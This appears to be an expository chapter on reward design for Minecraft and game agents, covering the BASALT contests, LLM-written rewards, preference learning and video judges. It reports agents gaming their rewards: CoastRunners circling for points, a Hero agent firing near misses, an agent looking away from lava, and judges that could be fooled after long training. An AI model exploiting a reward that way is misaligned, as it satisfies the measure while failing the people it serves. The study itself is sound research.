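A rule could still exist. A reward model is a program that turns an attempt into a number, so one that matched people's judgements perfectly would be a rule in a sense. But nobody would have written it by hand, and few people could read it. The claim that a person could write the rule down is harder to defend.

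### A boat race with the wrong score

In the best-known case of a score failing to measure what it was meant to, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the race. Players try to finish quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI researchers assumed the points would reflect racing ability and trained an agent to maximise them.

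The agent circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to reach three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

The points were probably a reasonable measure for people, who were trying to finish the race and hit targets as they went. They became a bad measure once an agent searched for whatever earned the most points. The same could happen with items in Minecraft. Experienced players may well own more than beginners, but an agent trained to own as much as possible won't necessarily play like an experienced player.

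DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a *shaping reward*, which means a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which strategy is best unless it is *potential-based*. In a potential-based reward, the designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), such as how far along the course the boat is, and rewards only the change in that number. If later rewards count in full, moving from *s* to *s′* earns

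$$r = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A boat that circles from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a* then earns

$$[\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)] + [\Phi(c) - \Phi(b)] + [\Phi(a) - \Phi(c)] = 0$$

so it gains nothing by circling. A designer could also have rewarded the boat's finishing position. CoastRunners is therefore an example of a bad rule where a good one was available, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that reward functions always fail. In Minecraft, the Diamond competition avoided the same loophole by rewarding each item only once. For the village house, Φ would have to measure how close the agent is to having built a good house, which is exactly what nobody knows how to write down.

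### Scoring settlements on four criteria

It may be possible to write down part of a definition and leave the rest to judges. The Generative Design in Minecraft contest, which began in 2018, works this way. Entrants submit a program that builds a settlement on a map it has not seen, and judges walk through the results. They give each program between 0 and 10 points in four categories:

- *Adaptability* is how well the settlement suits the terrain.
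- *Functionality* is what it offers to players and villagers, such as food, safety and easy routes.
- *Narrative* is how well it suggests a history and the kind of people who live there.
- *Aesthetics* covers its overall look. According to *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021), this is mainly about avoiding simple design errors that people notice immediately and algorithms don't.

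The organisers also defined the scores. A 5 is about what a naive human player would build, a 6 to 9 is what experts would build over a longer time, and a 10 would surprise the judges even if it came from a dedicated group of experts. The original proposal, *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC), Settlement Generation Competition* (2018), lists questions for judges to consider, such as whether the buildings use materials available nearby. The list is deliberately open-ended, since the last question under adaptability is whether the settlement adapts to the map in any other way.

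This was enough to pick a winner in 2018, when seven of the eight judges put the same program first out of four entries. It scored 5.42 for adaptability, 4.71 for functionality, 4.21 for aesthetics and 3.17 for narrative, for an overall score of 4.38. The judges agreed only moderately on the scores, with an average correlation of 0.51 between pairs.

Salge and colleagues set no numerical criteria. They feared that entrants would optimise for the numbers instead of designing settlements that suited the map, and they doubted that anyone had found sensible numbers. A program could measure how regularly the blocks are arranged, for example, but neither a perfectly regular settlement nor a random one would be good.

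Hervé and Salge (2021), in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*, later checked whether automatic measures could match the judges. (PCG, or procedural content generation, means creating parts of a game with an algorithm.) They ran ten of the contest's programs at 20 locations each and compared the measurements with the judges' scores. Measures related to size did badly. The overall score had a correlation of −0.14 with the share of space filled with blocks and −0.33 with the average size of flat surfaces. The program that filled the most space covered nearly the whole landscape with flat-roofed houses. These results give no support to a rule that bigger is better, though with only ten programs, the correlations are too weak to show that judges dislike large settlements.

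Counting useful blocks worked much better. The number of beds, chests, anvils and similar blocks, divided by the number of blocks the program added, correlated at 0.84 with the overall score. Hervé and Salge warn that this could be partly chance, because they tested about 70 correlations. No measure had a statistically clear relationship with adaptability or aesthetics.

The measure would also be a bad target. A program that added only a single chest to an empty field would get the highest possible score, because 100% of the blocks it placed would be useful. None of the ten entrants had reason to do this, because human judges were scoring them. Salge and colleagues were right to worry about what would happen once entrants knew the formula.

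The contest still relies on human judges. It received 20 submissions in 2021, according to *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022), and *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) still describes automatic evaluation of a whole map as challenging. The contest's four categories are a useful partial definition of a good settlement, because they give entrants and judges specific things to consider, but they fall far short of defining good play. The programs place blocks directly on the map, so they never have to gather wood or survive a night. The overall score also gives narrative and functionality equal weight, while a player who needs shelter might care more about functionality.

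### A prediction about hand-written rules

BASALT tested hand-written rules more directly, because entrants were free to use them. In a 2021 online discussion, a commenter complained that this made the contest less interesting. The commenter could imagine making the waterfall without machine learning, although it would take a massive amount of work, and suspected that rules might be viable for tasks this simple but not for more complex ones. The commenter wrote that the contest would be more interesting if designers did not know the tasks in advance.

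Shah replied that designers do know the task in advance when they build AI systems for the real world. He expected that entrants couldn't write a good reward function for these tasks, even though the rules allowed them to try.

Shah was less confident about hand-written behaviour, and conceded that the four tasks might be simple enough for it. But he predicted that it would not be enough unless designers put in so much effort that building a system that learned from demonstrations would have been quicker.

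A hand-written reward function for MakeWaterfall has to distinguish a beautiful waterfall from a dull one, whereas a hand-written script can make the agent climb a hill, empty a bucket and step back without any definition of beauty. If scripts like this did well, that would be evidence that the tasks were easier than Shah expected, but it would not show that anyone had written down what makes a waterfall good.

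### The 2021 results

According to Shah and colleagues, about 300 people registered for the first BASALT contest, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The table gives the scores of the top three teams and of the organisers' cloned agent. Zero is the average for each task.

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Organisers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
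| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS, the team of Goecks and colleagues, built its agent from learned and hand-written parts. People labelled 81,888 images from the recordings with descriptions such as "inside cave" or "at the top", and a network learned to recognise these situations. Another network learned to move around by imitating the recorded players. The team wrote the rest by hand, including the steps for building a pen or a house, an escape routine for when the agent fell into water, and the rules for switching between steps. In FindCave, for example, the agent threw its snowball as soon as the first network classified its surroundings as a cave with high confidence.

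The contest did not provide the agent's position, so the team also wrote a rule to estimate it. A walking player covers about 0.216 metres per step, and the program added up these distances to keep a map of where it had seen water or animals. But it could not reliably detect when the agent was stuck behind an obstacle, so the estimated position could keep moving while the agent stood still.

KAIROS won because of the waterfall task, which the commenter had imagined solving without machine learning. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, only slightly better than the organisers' agent at −0.14. The runner-up, obsidian, averaged 0.74 on those three. Its agents learned only by imitating the recordings, using nearly the same method for every task and no extra labels. NotYourRL also submitted agents trained by imitation, after a reward model did not visibly improve them.

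These results suggest that hand-written steps are very effective when a task is a short, fixed sequence. The top three teams were too close together to rank reliably, so the results do not suggest that such steps were a better general approach in 2021.

Goecks and colleagues also tested how much each part of their agent contributed. They compared the full agent with one that explored at random instead of using the learned movement network, with an agent trained only by behaviour cloning, and with human recordings from the contest. The table shows how well each was rated at the task.

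| Task | Cloned agent | Hand-written steps, random exploration | Hand-written steps, learned movement | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |

The full agent did better than the cloned one on every task, though only barely at finding caves. It scored slightly higher than human players at making waterfalls, but the difference is about as large as the uncertainty in the ratings, which came from only 268 comparisons by seven people. The organisers also had not guaranteed that every human recording showed a completed task. Human players did far better than the agent on the other three tasks.

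The version that Goecks and colleagues call "engineered" explored at random. By their description, it otherwise matched the full agent, so it still used the network trained on labelled images, although its name suggests hand-written rules alone. That network recognised caves and hilltops, which would be hard to do with hand-written rules. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment how well an agent with no learned parts would have done.

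The winning entry does not refute Shah's prediction, because it relied on tens of thousands of human labels and no entry found caves nearly as often as people do. But it does provide some evidence against the prediction. When KAIROS could not get an agent to learn something from the recordings, such as building a house, the team wrote the steps by hand, and this worked better than cloning. To test the claim about effort, we would also need to know how many hours the team spent on its scripts and how many an equally good learning system would have taken.

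### The 2022 results

Entrants had a better starting point in 2022 because they could build on VPT, which could already explore Minecraft. Participation grew to 446 people in 63 teams. Milani and colleagues also recorded two expert players doing the tasks in the same worlds as the agents, so this time the scores show how far the agents were behind the experts. The 2022 scores cannot be compared with those from 2021.

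| Task | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Organisers' agent | Human player 1 | Human player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Waterfall | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | 1.94 | 2.42 |
| Animal pen | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| House | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | 2.17 | 2.43 |

GoUp won clearly by combining learned and scripted parts, much as KAIROS had the year before. A version of VPT moved the agent around, and networks trained on hand-labelled images recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts handled most of the other steps. To build a house, the agent followed fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors, and a program used straight lines in the image to keep it facing the right way.

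UniTeam's agent instead searched the recordings for the situation most like its current one and copied what the player had done next, until the two situations became too different or 128 steps had passed. This produced the best score for finding caves but helped little with building. voggite improved on simple cloning by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring out the water.

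The most surprising result is on the house task, which the organisers had meant to be the hardest and on which nobody made much progress in 2021. In 2022, GoUp used hard-coded building steps to close a little over half of the gap between the organisers' agent and the human players, while no other team in the final ranking scored above 0.04. On the animal pen task, where the agent has to lead moving animals, GoUp closed less than a fifth of the gap.

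This is better evidence for the commenter than the 2021 contest was. Scripts helped most with a task that Shah and colleagues had chosen because it was hard to specify. But the other entries often struggled to place blocks at all, so almost any standing house would have beaten them. A script that places walls and doors in a fixed sequence can win that comparison without any rule for matching the village's style or choosing a good site. As agents improve, judges will be choosing between standing houses, and a fixed design will be much less of an advantage.

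In 2022, KAIROS abandoned its winning approach and trained an agent partly on people's live comparisons. The agent scored −0.36, slightly below the organisers' agent. At that stage, a team had a better chance of winning by writing scripts than by following the purpose of the contest.

Neither contest produced a successful hand-written reward function, and none of the prizewinners relied on one. Shah's view of reward functions has therefore held up, although the contests can't show that writing one was impossible. He was too pessimistic about hand-written behaviour if the standard is beating other entries, but not if it is doing the tasks as well as a person. The commenter's other point also stands, because GoUp's house-building script is useless for an activity that its designers did not know about.

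### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can write a reward function in seconds and revise it as often as necessary, so rules might require less effort. Li and colleagues built a system in which GPT-4 writes the reward as a short program and checks it for mistakes. After the agent has trained, GPT-4 reads records of ten failed attempts, suggests what went wrong, and corrects the program.

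The program has two parts, one for final success or disaster and the other for progress along the way. The model chooses only whether each part is positive, negative or zero, so the reward at each step is

$$R = \text{sgn}(\text{outcome}) + 0.1 \times \text{sgn}(\text{progress})$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. This keeps the model from having to fine-tune the size of each reward.

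The reward for finding diamond ore took several revisions. The agent learned to earn the reward for movement by pacing back and forth, so the model rewarded it for visiting new places instead. The agent also kept dying in lava, so the model added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then learned to look up or down, away from the lava, which also stopped it from exploring. Finally, the model added a penalty for tilting the view too far, and the agent learned to turn left or right and carry on searching.

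With the finished reward, the agent found ore in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 38.9% for the imitation-trained agent it started from, and escaped from lava 70% of the time, up from 46.8%. Without the analysis of failed attempts, it found ore only 40.5% of the time. The system also raised the success rate for approaching a cow from 22.4% to 56.3%.

In all of these tasks, a program could check whether the agent had succeeded. For example, standing within two blocks of diamond ore counted as finding it. The model received the agent's success rate along with records of failed attempts, so it could tell that tilting the view to avoid seeing lava did not help the search. There is no such check for whether a waterfall is beautiful, so a reward that produced ugly ones might never be corrected. Newer models can probably write better code than GPT-4, but they would still lack this check. The rewards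 for these tasks also used the distance to each type of visible block, which BASALT's rules would have prohibited even during training.

People also leave loopholes in simple rewards. The team that had rewarded VPT's agent for rare items also tried to teach it to make an iron sword, in five stages that each rewarded the materials for the next. The agent lost 50 points for dying and 0.1 for every step, to make it hurry. The penalty for 500 steps, or 25 seconds of play, therefore equalled the penalty for dying. If death ended the attempt and later penalties counted in full, an agent that expected to earn nothing more would have done better to walk into lava than to keep trying for another minute. The team had believed that the scheme gave the agent no incentive to do anything except the current stage.

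The agent doesn't seem to have discovered this. It either kept to its old habits or wandered at random, and made no meaningful progress towards the sword. The team suspected that it was still pursuing a goal from its earlier training. A simpler explanation is that it had too little practice. Each stage lasted 10,000 steps. Even if all ten copies of the game ran for that long, the agent played for less than an hour and a half in each stage, whereas VPT's agent had spent roughly 194,000 hours learning to find diamonds.

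## Can a model learn what people prefer?

Nobody has written a rule that recognises a good village house, but most people can say which of two houses they like better. Preference learning uses such answers to train a reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics. Applied to the village house, their procedure would go as follows:

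1. The agent tries to build houses, and software records its attempts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from the recordings. For each pair, the person chooses the better clip, calls the two equal, or skips them because they can't be compared.
3. The reward model trains on these answers until it can predict them.
4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's numbers as its reward.
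5. The agent now builds differently, so the person compares clips of its new attempts. The reward model learns from the old and new answers together, and the cycle continues.

In the original experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two one- or two-second clips. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as agents that received the real reward. The Atari experiments used 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. The researchers could not see how to write a reward function for a backflip, but they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour.

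Clips of house building would have to be longer than two seconds, which is only 40 steps of Minecraft, enough to place a few blocks. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand a short clip. They suggested that confusing clips might explain why an agent trained on human comparisons failed to beat the first level of the Atari game Q\*bert. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but took longer to watch.

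### How the reward model learns from an answer

If the reward model's totals for clips A and B are *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the Bradley–Terry formula can also be written as:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Training minimises a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the person's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{the person's choice})$$

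Suppose the model gives a cottage a total of 1 and a long wall a total of 2. It then predicts a 27% chance that the person will choose the cottage. The person chooses the cottage, so the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The loss falls fastest if the cottage's total rises and the wall's total falls, each in proportion to 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If we move both totals by half that amount, they become 1.37 and 1.63, the predicted chance rises to 43%, and the loss drops to 0.84. If the model had already given the cottage a 95% chance, the correction would have been in proportion to 0.05, so training makes its largest corrections where the model's predictions are most wrong.

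Training changes the totals indirectly, by changing the numbers inside the network. Each change therefore also affects the totals of other cottages and walls, including ones that nobody has compared. This lets a few thousand answers cover millions of moments of play, but it can also spread a mistake.

People sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability never falls below 5%. If the model gave the cottage a 1 in 10,000 chance and the person chose it by accident, the loss would be about 3.0 instead of 9.2, and the mistake would distort the model less. A draw counts as half an answer for each clip and pushes their totals closer together. Some draws are useful, but a reward model would have learned little from the first BASALT contest, where most comparisons were draws.

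The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the prediction, so a reward model can learn that one house is better than another without learning whether either is any good. This lack of a baseline matters when an agent can end an episode early, as in the Hopper experiment with a constant reward. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making all their episodes the same length.

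### Is judging easier than doing?

Preference learning is most useful when people can recognise good behaviour that they cannot produce or describe. Jan Leike, who then led DeepMind's agent alignment team, described the central claim as "evaluation is easier than behavior" in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He cannot do a backflip, for example, but he can watch a video and say whether an agent has done one.

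Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), assume that for many tasks, though not all, checking a result is easier than producing it. One exception is a yes-or-no question, since checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They argue that asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. They also assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, partly because machine learning has coped well with other vague ideas, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They present both assumptions as claims for research to test.

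Leike's claim fits the waterfall task well, since people who have never played Minecraft can say which of two waterfalls is prettier. It fits other activities less well. People don't want to spend a month watching a cathedral being built, and a judge can't tell from outside whether an automatic mining machine works. Judging whether a newly invented game is fun may require playing it for an evening, which is no easier than the agent's own play.

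Leike proposes training other agents to help with the judging. His example is an agent that designs a computer chip. No person could understand the whole design, but one helper could report on its speed and another on how hot it would get. For the village house, one helper could photograph every wall from both sides, and another could list every village block the agent had changed. People would train the helpers with the same procedure, since a photograph of a wall is easy to check. In 2019 this was only an idea, and Leike said researchers had done little work on how the helpers' errors would add up.

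### Reward for near misses

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Leike gives an example from the Atari game Hero, in which the player earns points for shooting spiders with a laser. The reward model had learned to reward moments when a shot was about to hit. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, start firing and then turn round, so that the shot went the other way. The spider survived, so the agent could repeat this and keep collecting the reward.

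In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games with both recordings of an expert and up to 6,800 comparisons. They then took the reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than those that had trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

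When feedback continued during training, such tricks did not last. Once an agent used one often enough, clips of it were compared with clips of better play and lost, and the reward model learned to stop rewarding it. Continued feedback had also mattered in Pong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

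In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, however, a program compared the clips by checking which had earned more points, so its feedback was always accurate about whether the spider survived. A person watching clips of less than two seconds could mistake the same near miss for a hit, as the reward model did, and more feedback from that person would not help. The result shows that continued feedback can close loopholes when the feedback is accurate. It would not close a loophole in the village house task that the judges can't see, such as a missing back wall.

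Real people gave better feedback than the program in Beamrider but clearly worse feedback in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some seemed to prefer clips in which the agent explored in a particular direction, presumably to encourage it. The agent then got stuck repeating the behaviour they had encouraged. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also marked the agent down for dying, although the game's score does not. Ibarz and colleagues count this as a mismatch between the reward model and the true reward, which is reasonable if the goal is a high score. But if the goal is to learn what people prefer, the reward model correctly penalised dying and should not be judged against the score.

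Unlike an agent that only copies people, an agent trained with this method can also become better than its teachers. In Pong and Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored higher than people do. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The recordings still typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, because the agent learned from them how to reach parts of a game that it would not have found by itself.

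### Inferring preferences from recordings

DIP-RL applied a version of this procedure to chopping trees in Minecraft. Novoseller and colleagues used software instead of people to compare stretches of recorded human play with stretches of the agent's play, and the software always labelled the human play as preferred.

The agent could collect at most four logs per episode, and it trained for 800,000 steps, or about 11 hours of play. Novoseller and colleagues compared it with three other agents. One learned to imitate the human recordings, and another learned from the actual number of logs it collected. The third used a simpler method called SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to every moment in the human recordings and 0 to everything the agent does.

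DIP-RL collected all four logs in its best episode, as the human players always did. The best episode is a weak measure, because one lucky attempt during training can raise it. DIP-RL's average over all training episodes was about two and a half times that of the agent that received the real reward, and SQIL's average was 13.8% higher than DIP-RL's.

The comparison with SQIL is the most informative about the reward model, because both agents learned from the same recordings and used the same network to process images. SQIL has no model of preferences, yet it collected more logs on average than DIP-RL. DIP-RL's advantage over the agent with the real reward therefore probably comes from the recordings. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that DIP-RL's reward was less stable because it kept changing during training. They also argue that DIP-RL has more potential than SQIL, since it can give the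 agent a high reward for playing well.

That potential conflicts with how they chose the answers. If the agent chopped wood as well as a person, the software would still mark it as worse every time. The reward model would then learn to tell human play from the agent's, even by differences unrelated to chopping. It might penalise a harmless habit, such as looking up at the sky, just because the people in the recordings didn't have it. This is a minor problem while the agent is much worse than people, but it grows as the agent improves. Comparisons made by people would fix it, since a person could prefer the agent's attempt.

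The task also had a simple score, and every episode began in the same place. DIP-RL therefore shows that the procedure can run in Minecraft, but not that a reward model can learn anything as vague as the style of a village. BASALT's tasks did involve goals that vague, but neither NotYourRL nor KAIROS got visibly better results on them from a reward model.

### Marking progress in a playhouse

A much larger experiment used a simulated house full of toys and furniture. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Josh Abramson, Arun Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to carry out spoken-style requests and answer questions. A person in the same house might ask it to put a roll of tissue in the bathtub or make a row of yellow fruit. People could choose their own requests, so the researchers could not write a reward function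 for each one.

The agent first learned by imitating people who had played in pairs, one giving instructions and the other following them. People then gave the agent instructions in five-minute episodes. Other people watched the recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. They gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the tissue roll and a negative one when it dropped the roll on the floor. They made about 14 marks per episode and 5.1 million in total.

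The researchers treated each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. If a person made a positive mark between an earlier moment *s* and a later moment *t*, the model learned to give *t* a higher value, *U*, than *s*, using the same Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers did not ask people to compare two episodes because the episodes had too little in common. One person might have asked for a tower while another asked about the colour of a chair.

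The agent's reward at each step was the change in *U*. Like other potential-based rewards, this gives the agent no net reward for going in circles, such as repeatedly picking up and dropping the tissue. For the village house, a designer could not write down the measure of progress, but a model might learn it from people's marks.

The researchers also made some wrong examples automatically by replacing the person's instruction with one from another episode, so that the agent's behaviour no longer matched it. This taught the reward model to judge behaviour against the instruction. Without such examples, a model could learn that picking things up is usually good, whatever the person asked for.

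The finished agent succeeded at 89% of the requests and questions that people gave it live. The paper gives this as 92% of the human success rate in one place and 93% in another, so people must have succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent also did significantly better than one trained only by imitation, and succeeded about twice as often on requests to put one object next to another.

Abramson and colleagues compared the agent trained on human marks with another trained on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or counting. The second agent did well on those tasks. But it did poorly when tested on 162 situations from real conversations in which people had tried to give difficult instructions. The agent trained on human marks did much better, presumably because the marks covered far more kinds of request. A fairer test would have used rewards written for just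 as many kinds of request, but writing those rewards is difficult, which is the main argument for learning from people.

More feedback on new behaviour also helped. For requests to build a tower, the team recorded 55,000 episodes, trained a reward model and an agent, and then recorded another 66,000 episodes with the improved agent. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people on a tower-building test.

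This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn people's judgements in a three-dimensional world well enough to train an agent, but it took 364,690 marked episodes. These add up to about 30,000 hours of play, although people could skip through the recordings. By comparison, BASALT allowed ten hours of live feedback for four tasks.

The marks also favour short-term progress. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid a step that people usually mark as a mistake, even when the step is necessary. In Minecraft, someone who marks each moment as it comes may give an agent a negative mark for knocking down a crooked wall it is about to rebuild, because knocking down a wall usually looks like a mistake. Asking people to judge the finished house would avoid this, but the agent would get only one judgement for half an hour of work.

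During training, the agent heard recorded instructions that stayed the same whatever it did. If it asked which of two red cups the person meant, nobody answered. An assistant on a Minecraft server would constantly need to ask such questions, so training it on replayed instructions would leave out an important part of the job.

### Teaching an agent to prefer one route

Even a reward model that predicts preferences accurately can fail to produce the preferred behaviour. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) found this in Bleeding Edge, a commercial game in which two teams of four fight on a group of islands. Each player starts on a small island and runs to one of three jumppads, which launch players onto the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose the same jumppad.

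The researchers followed the usual steps for training a chatbot. A network first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play, much as a language model first learns from a large collection of text. This agent reached a jumppad in 56% of attempts. It then learned to imitate 300 good examples, 100 for each jumppad, which raised its success rate to 89% and spread its choices more evenly among the jumppads. Finally, a reward model learned which jumppad the researchers preferred, and the agent trained on its predictions.

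With about 100 comparisons, the reward model could predict more than 90% of preferences correctly if it started from the network that had learned to play. A version that processed the images without this network did worse. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in less than an hour. If the result carried over to Minecraft, where a reward model could start from a network like VPT, collecting enough comparisons would take very little human time.

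Training the agent took longer. For the left jumppad, 9,600 attempts, or about a day of play, were enough. For the right one, the agent's success rate reached only about 40% in the same time, although the task looked equally difficult. The researchers traced this to where its earlier successful attempts had started. Players start from one of four places, two of them on the right, but only 1% of the attempts that had reached the right jumppad started from those two. So in about half of its episodes, the agent hardly ever did what the reward model would have rewarded.

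The solution was to train the agent to imitate the 20% of recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest before continuing with reinforcement learning. After this extra step, the agent learned to go right within the same day of play.

A Minecraft agent could easily have the same problem. Suppose a reward model recognises beautiful houses perfectly, but the agent has only ever built heaps of planks. All its attempts would earn about the same low reward, so it would have little to learn from. This may be partly why preference learning did badly in BASALT while scripts did well. A script can get an agent to build a house that people can judge, without using any information about their taste.

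Jelley and colleagues did not use human preferences either. A program ranked attempts that reached the chosen jumppad above those that did not, and ranked the faster attempt higher when two were otherwise equal. The program could also have served as a reward function, so they could measure exactly how well each stage worked. People's preferences about houses are less consistent, so a reward model trained on them would almost certainly need more than 100 comparisons.

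### Judges that need no new labels

Collecting judgements for every new task is slow, so some researchers use models that have already learned about Minecraft, or about people, from other sources. They ask these models to judge attempts at tasks that nobody has labelled.

Fan and colleagues built such a model, MineCLIP, for the MineDojo tasks. They trained it on narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, where players tend to talk about what they are doing. It learned to give a short clip a high score when paired with the words spoken at that moment, and a low score when paired with words from elsewhere. MineCLIP can then reward an agent for hunting a cow by scoring how well the last few frames of the agent's play match a sentence about hunting a cow, so nobody has to judge the agent's attempts.

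The researchers checked MineCLIP against human judgements on four creative tasks: finding an ocean, finding a portal to the Nether, digging a hole and laying a carpet. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed successes and false alarms, were at least 97% on all four. These tasks are easy to recognise from a few frames; an ocean, for example, fills half the screen. But a 16-frame clip can't show whether an agent damaged a village an hour ago or whether a house has a back wall.

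Play can also match a caption closely without being good. YouTube narrators say what they are doing much more often than how well they are doing it. A model could learn from their videos what a waterfall looks like but learn very little about which waterfalls people find beautiful.

Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for MCU. For each task, the model writes the criteria for a good attempt, then uses images from the recording to rate aspects such as progress, control, choice of materials and creativity separately. Unlike MineCLIP, it can assess a whole attempt and explain its rating. Its ratings agreed with people's 91.5% of the time.

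How impressive this agreement is depends on how similar the attempts are. If one agent builds a house and another stands in a field, any judge will agree with people about which is better. Agreement on pairs of finished houses would be stronger evidence. The judge may also be too generous, which would help explain why VPT scored almost as well without instructions as STEVE-1 did with them. People would need to watch some of the recordings to find out.

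### How well do video judges agree with people in 2026?

Newer models can process much more of a recording, and several benchmarks from 2026 have compared them with people. *PlaySuite* (2026) comes closest to the problem of judging play. Six people watched 60 videos of AI systems playing small independent games and rated the systems' progress on a five-level scale, without knowing which system was playing. They also answered nine yes-or-no questions about milestones. Four video models judged the same videos.

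| Judge | Agreement with people on milestones | Within one level of a person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.9% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 77.9% | 81.2% |

Two people were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time, so the best models came close to agreeing with a person as often as another person would. However, agreement within one level is a generous standard. Two ratings picked at random from five levels would meet it 52% of the time, and a judge that always chose the middle level would meet it whenever a person chose any of the middle three. The larger Qwen model was no better than the smaller one on milestones, so using a bigger judge may not help. All of these questions were about progress, rather than whether the play was enjoyable to watch or the result attractive.

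In other benchmarks, models judge games that AI coding agents have built. This differs from judging how an agent plays, but it involves similar questions about whether something works and looks good.

*SWE-Game* (2026) compared a video judge with programs that test a game directly. People had checked 1,200 statements about 100 games, such as whether a mechanic worked. The programs caught 94% of the defects and the video judge about 75%. A fault that does not show on screen is hard for any viewer to find, human or model. It makes sense to use programs for the parts of a task they can check, such as whether the fence of an animal pen has a gap, and a judge only for the rest.

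*GameAnything* (2026) used a more elaborate judge, which also had agents play each game to test it. On 40 games, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with two people's scores and differed from them by an average of 8.8 points out of 100. The judge ranked the six models that had built the games in the same order as the people did. An average error of 8.8 points matters little when models are far apart, but it would matter more in a contest as close as the first BASALT.

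Model judges and people may agree least on taste. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 was slightly more lenient than people overall, and people were stricter about art, presentation and depth of content. The researchers describe this as a preliminary check on a small sample. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for BASALT-style tasks, because a judge that is lenient about appearance would score a dull waterfall almost as highly as a beautiful one.

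All these figures measure agreement on existing recordings or games. The reward models in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments also fitted their data well, but new agents trained on them found loopholes. A judge that agrees with people about today's agents could fail in the same way once an agent has trained on its ratings for millions of steps. To test this, researchers could train a Minecraft agent on a judge's ratings and have people compare attempts from different stages of training. If the ratings kept rising after people stopped seeing any improvement, the agent would have learned to get high ratings from the judge instead of doing what people prefer.

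## Can many people's preferences be combined into one score?

Even a perfect video judge would have to match some particular person's preferences, because people want different things from the same village. One person may care most about a handsome roof, and another about whether the agent trampled a farm. Shah and colleagues concede in a footnote to their BASALT proposal that learning from human feedback "does not solve the issue that different people may reasonably disagree" about a user's wellbeing. The contest still had to combine thousands of choices by different judges into one ranking, and in 2021 the winner depended on the formula used.

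### From comparisons to a final score

The organisers first use the judges' comparisons to rate every agent on each task. They then put the ratings for the four tasks on a common scale and average them.

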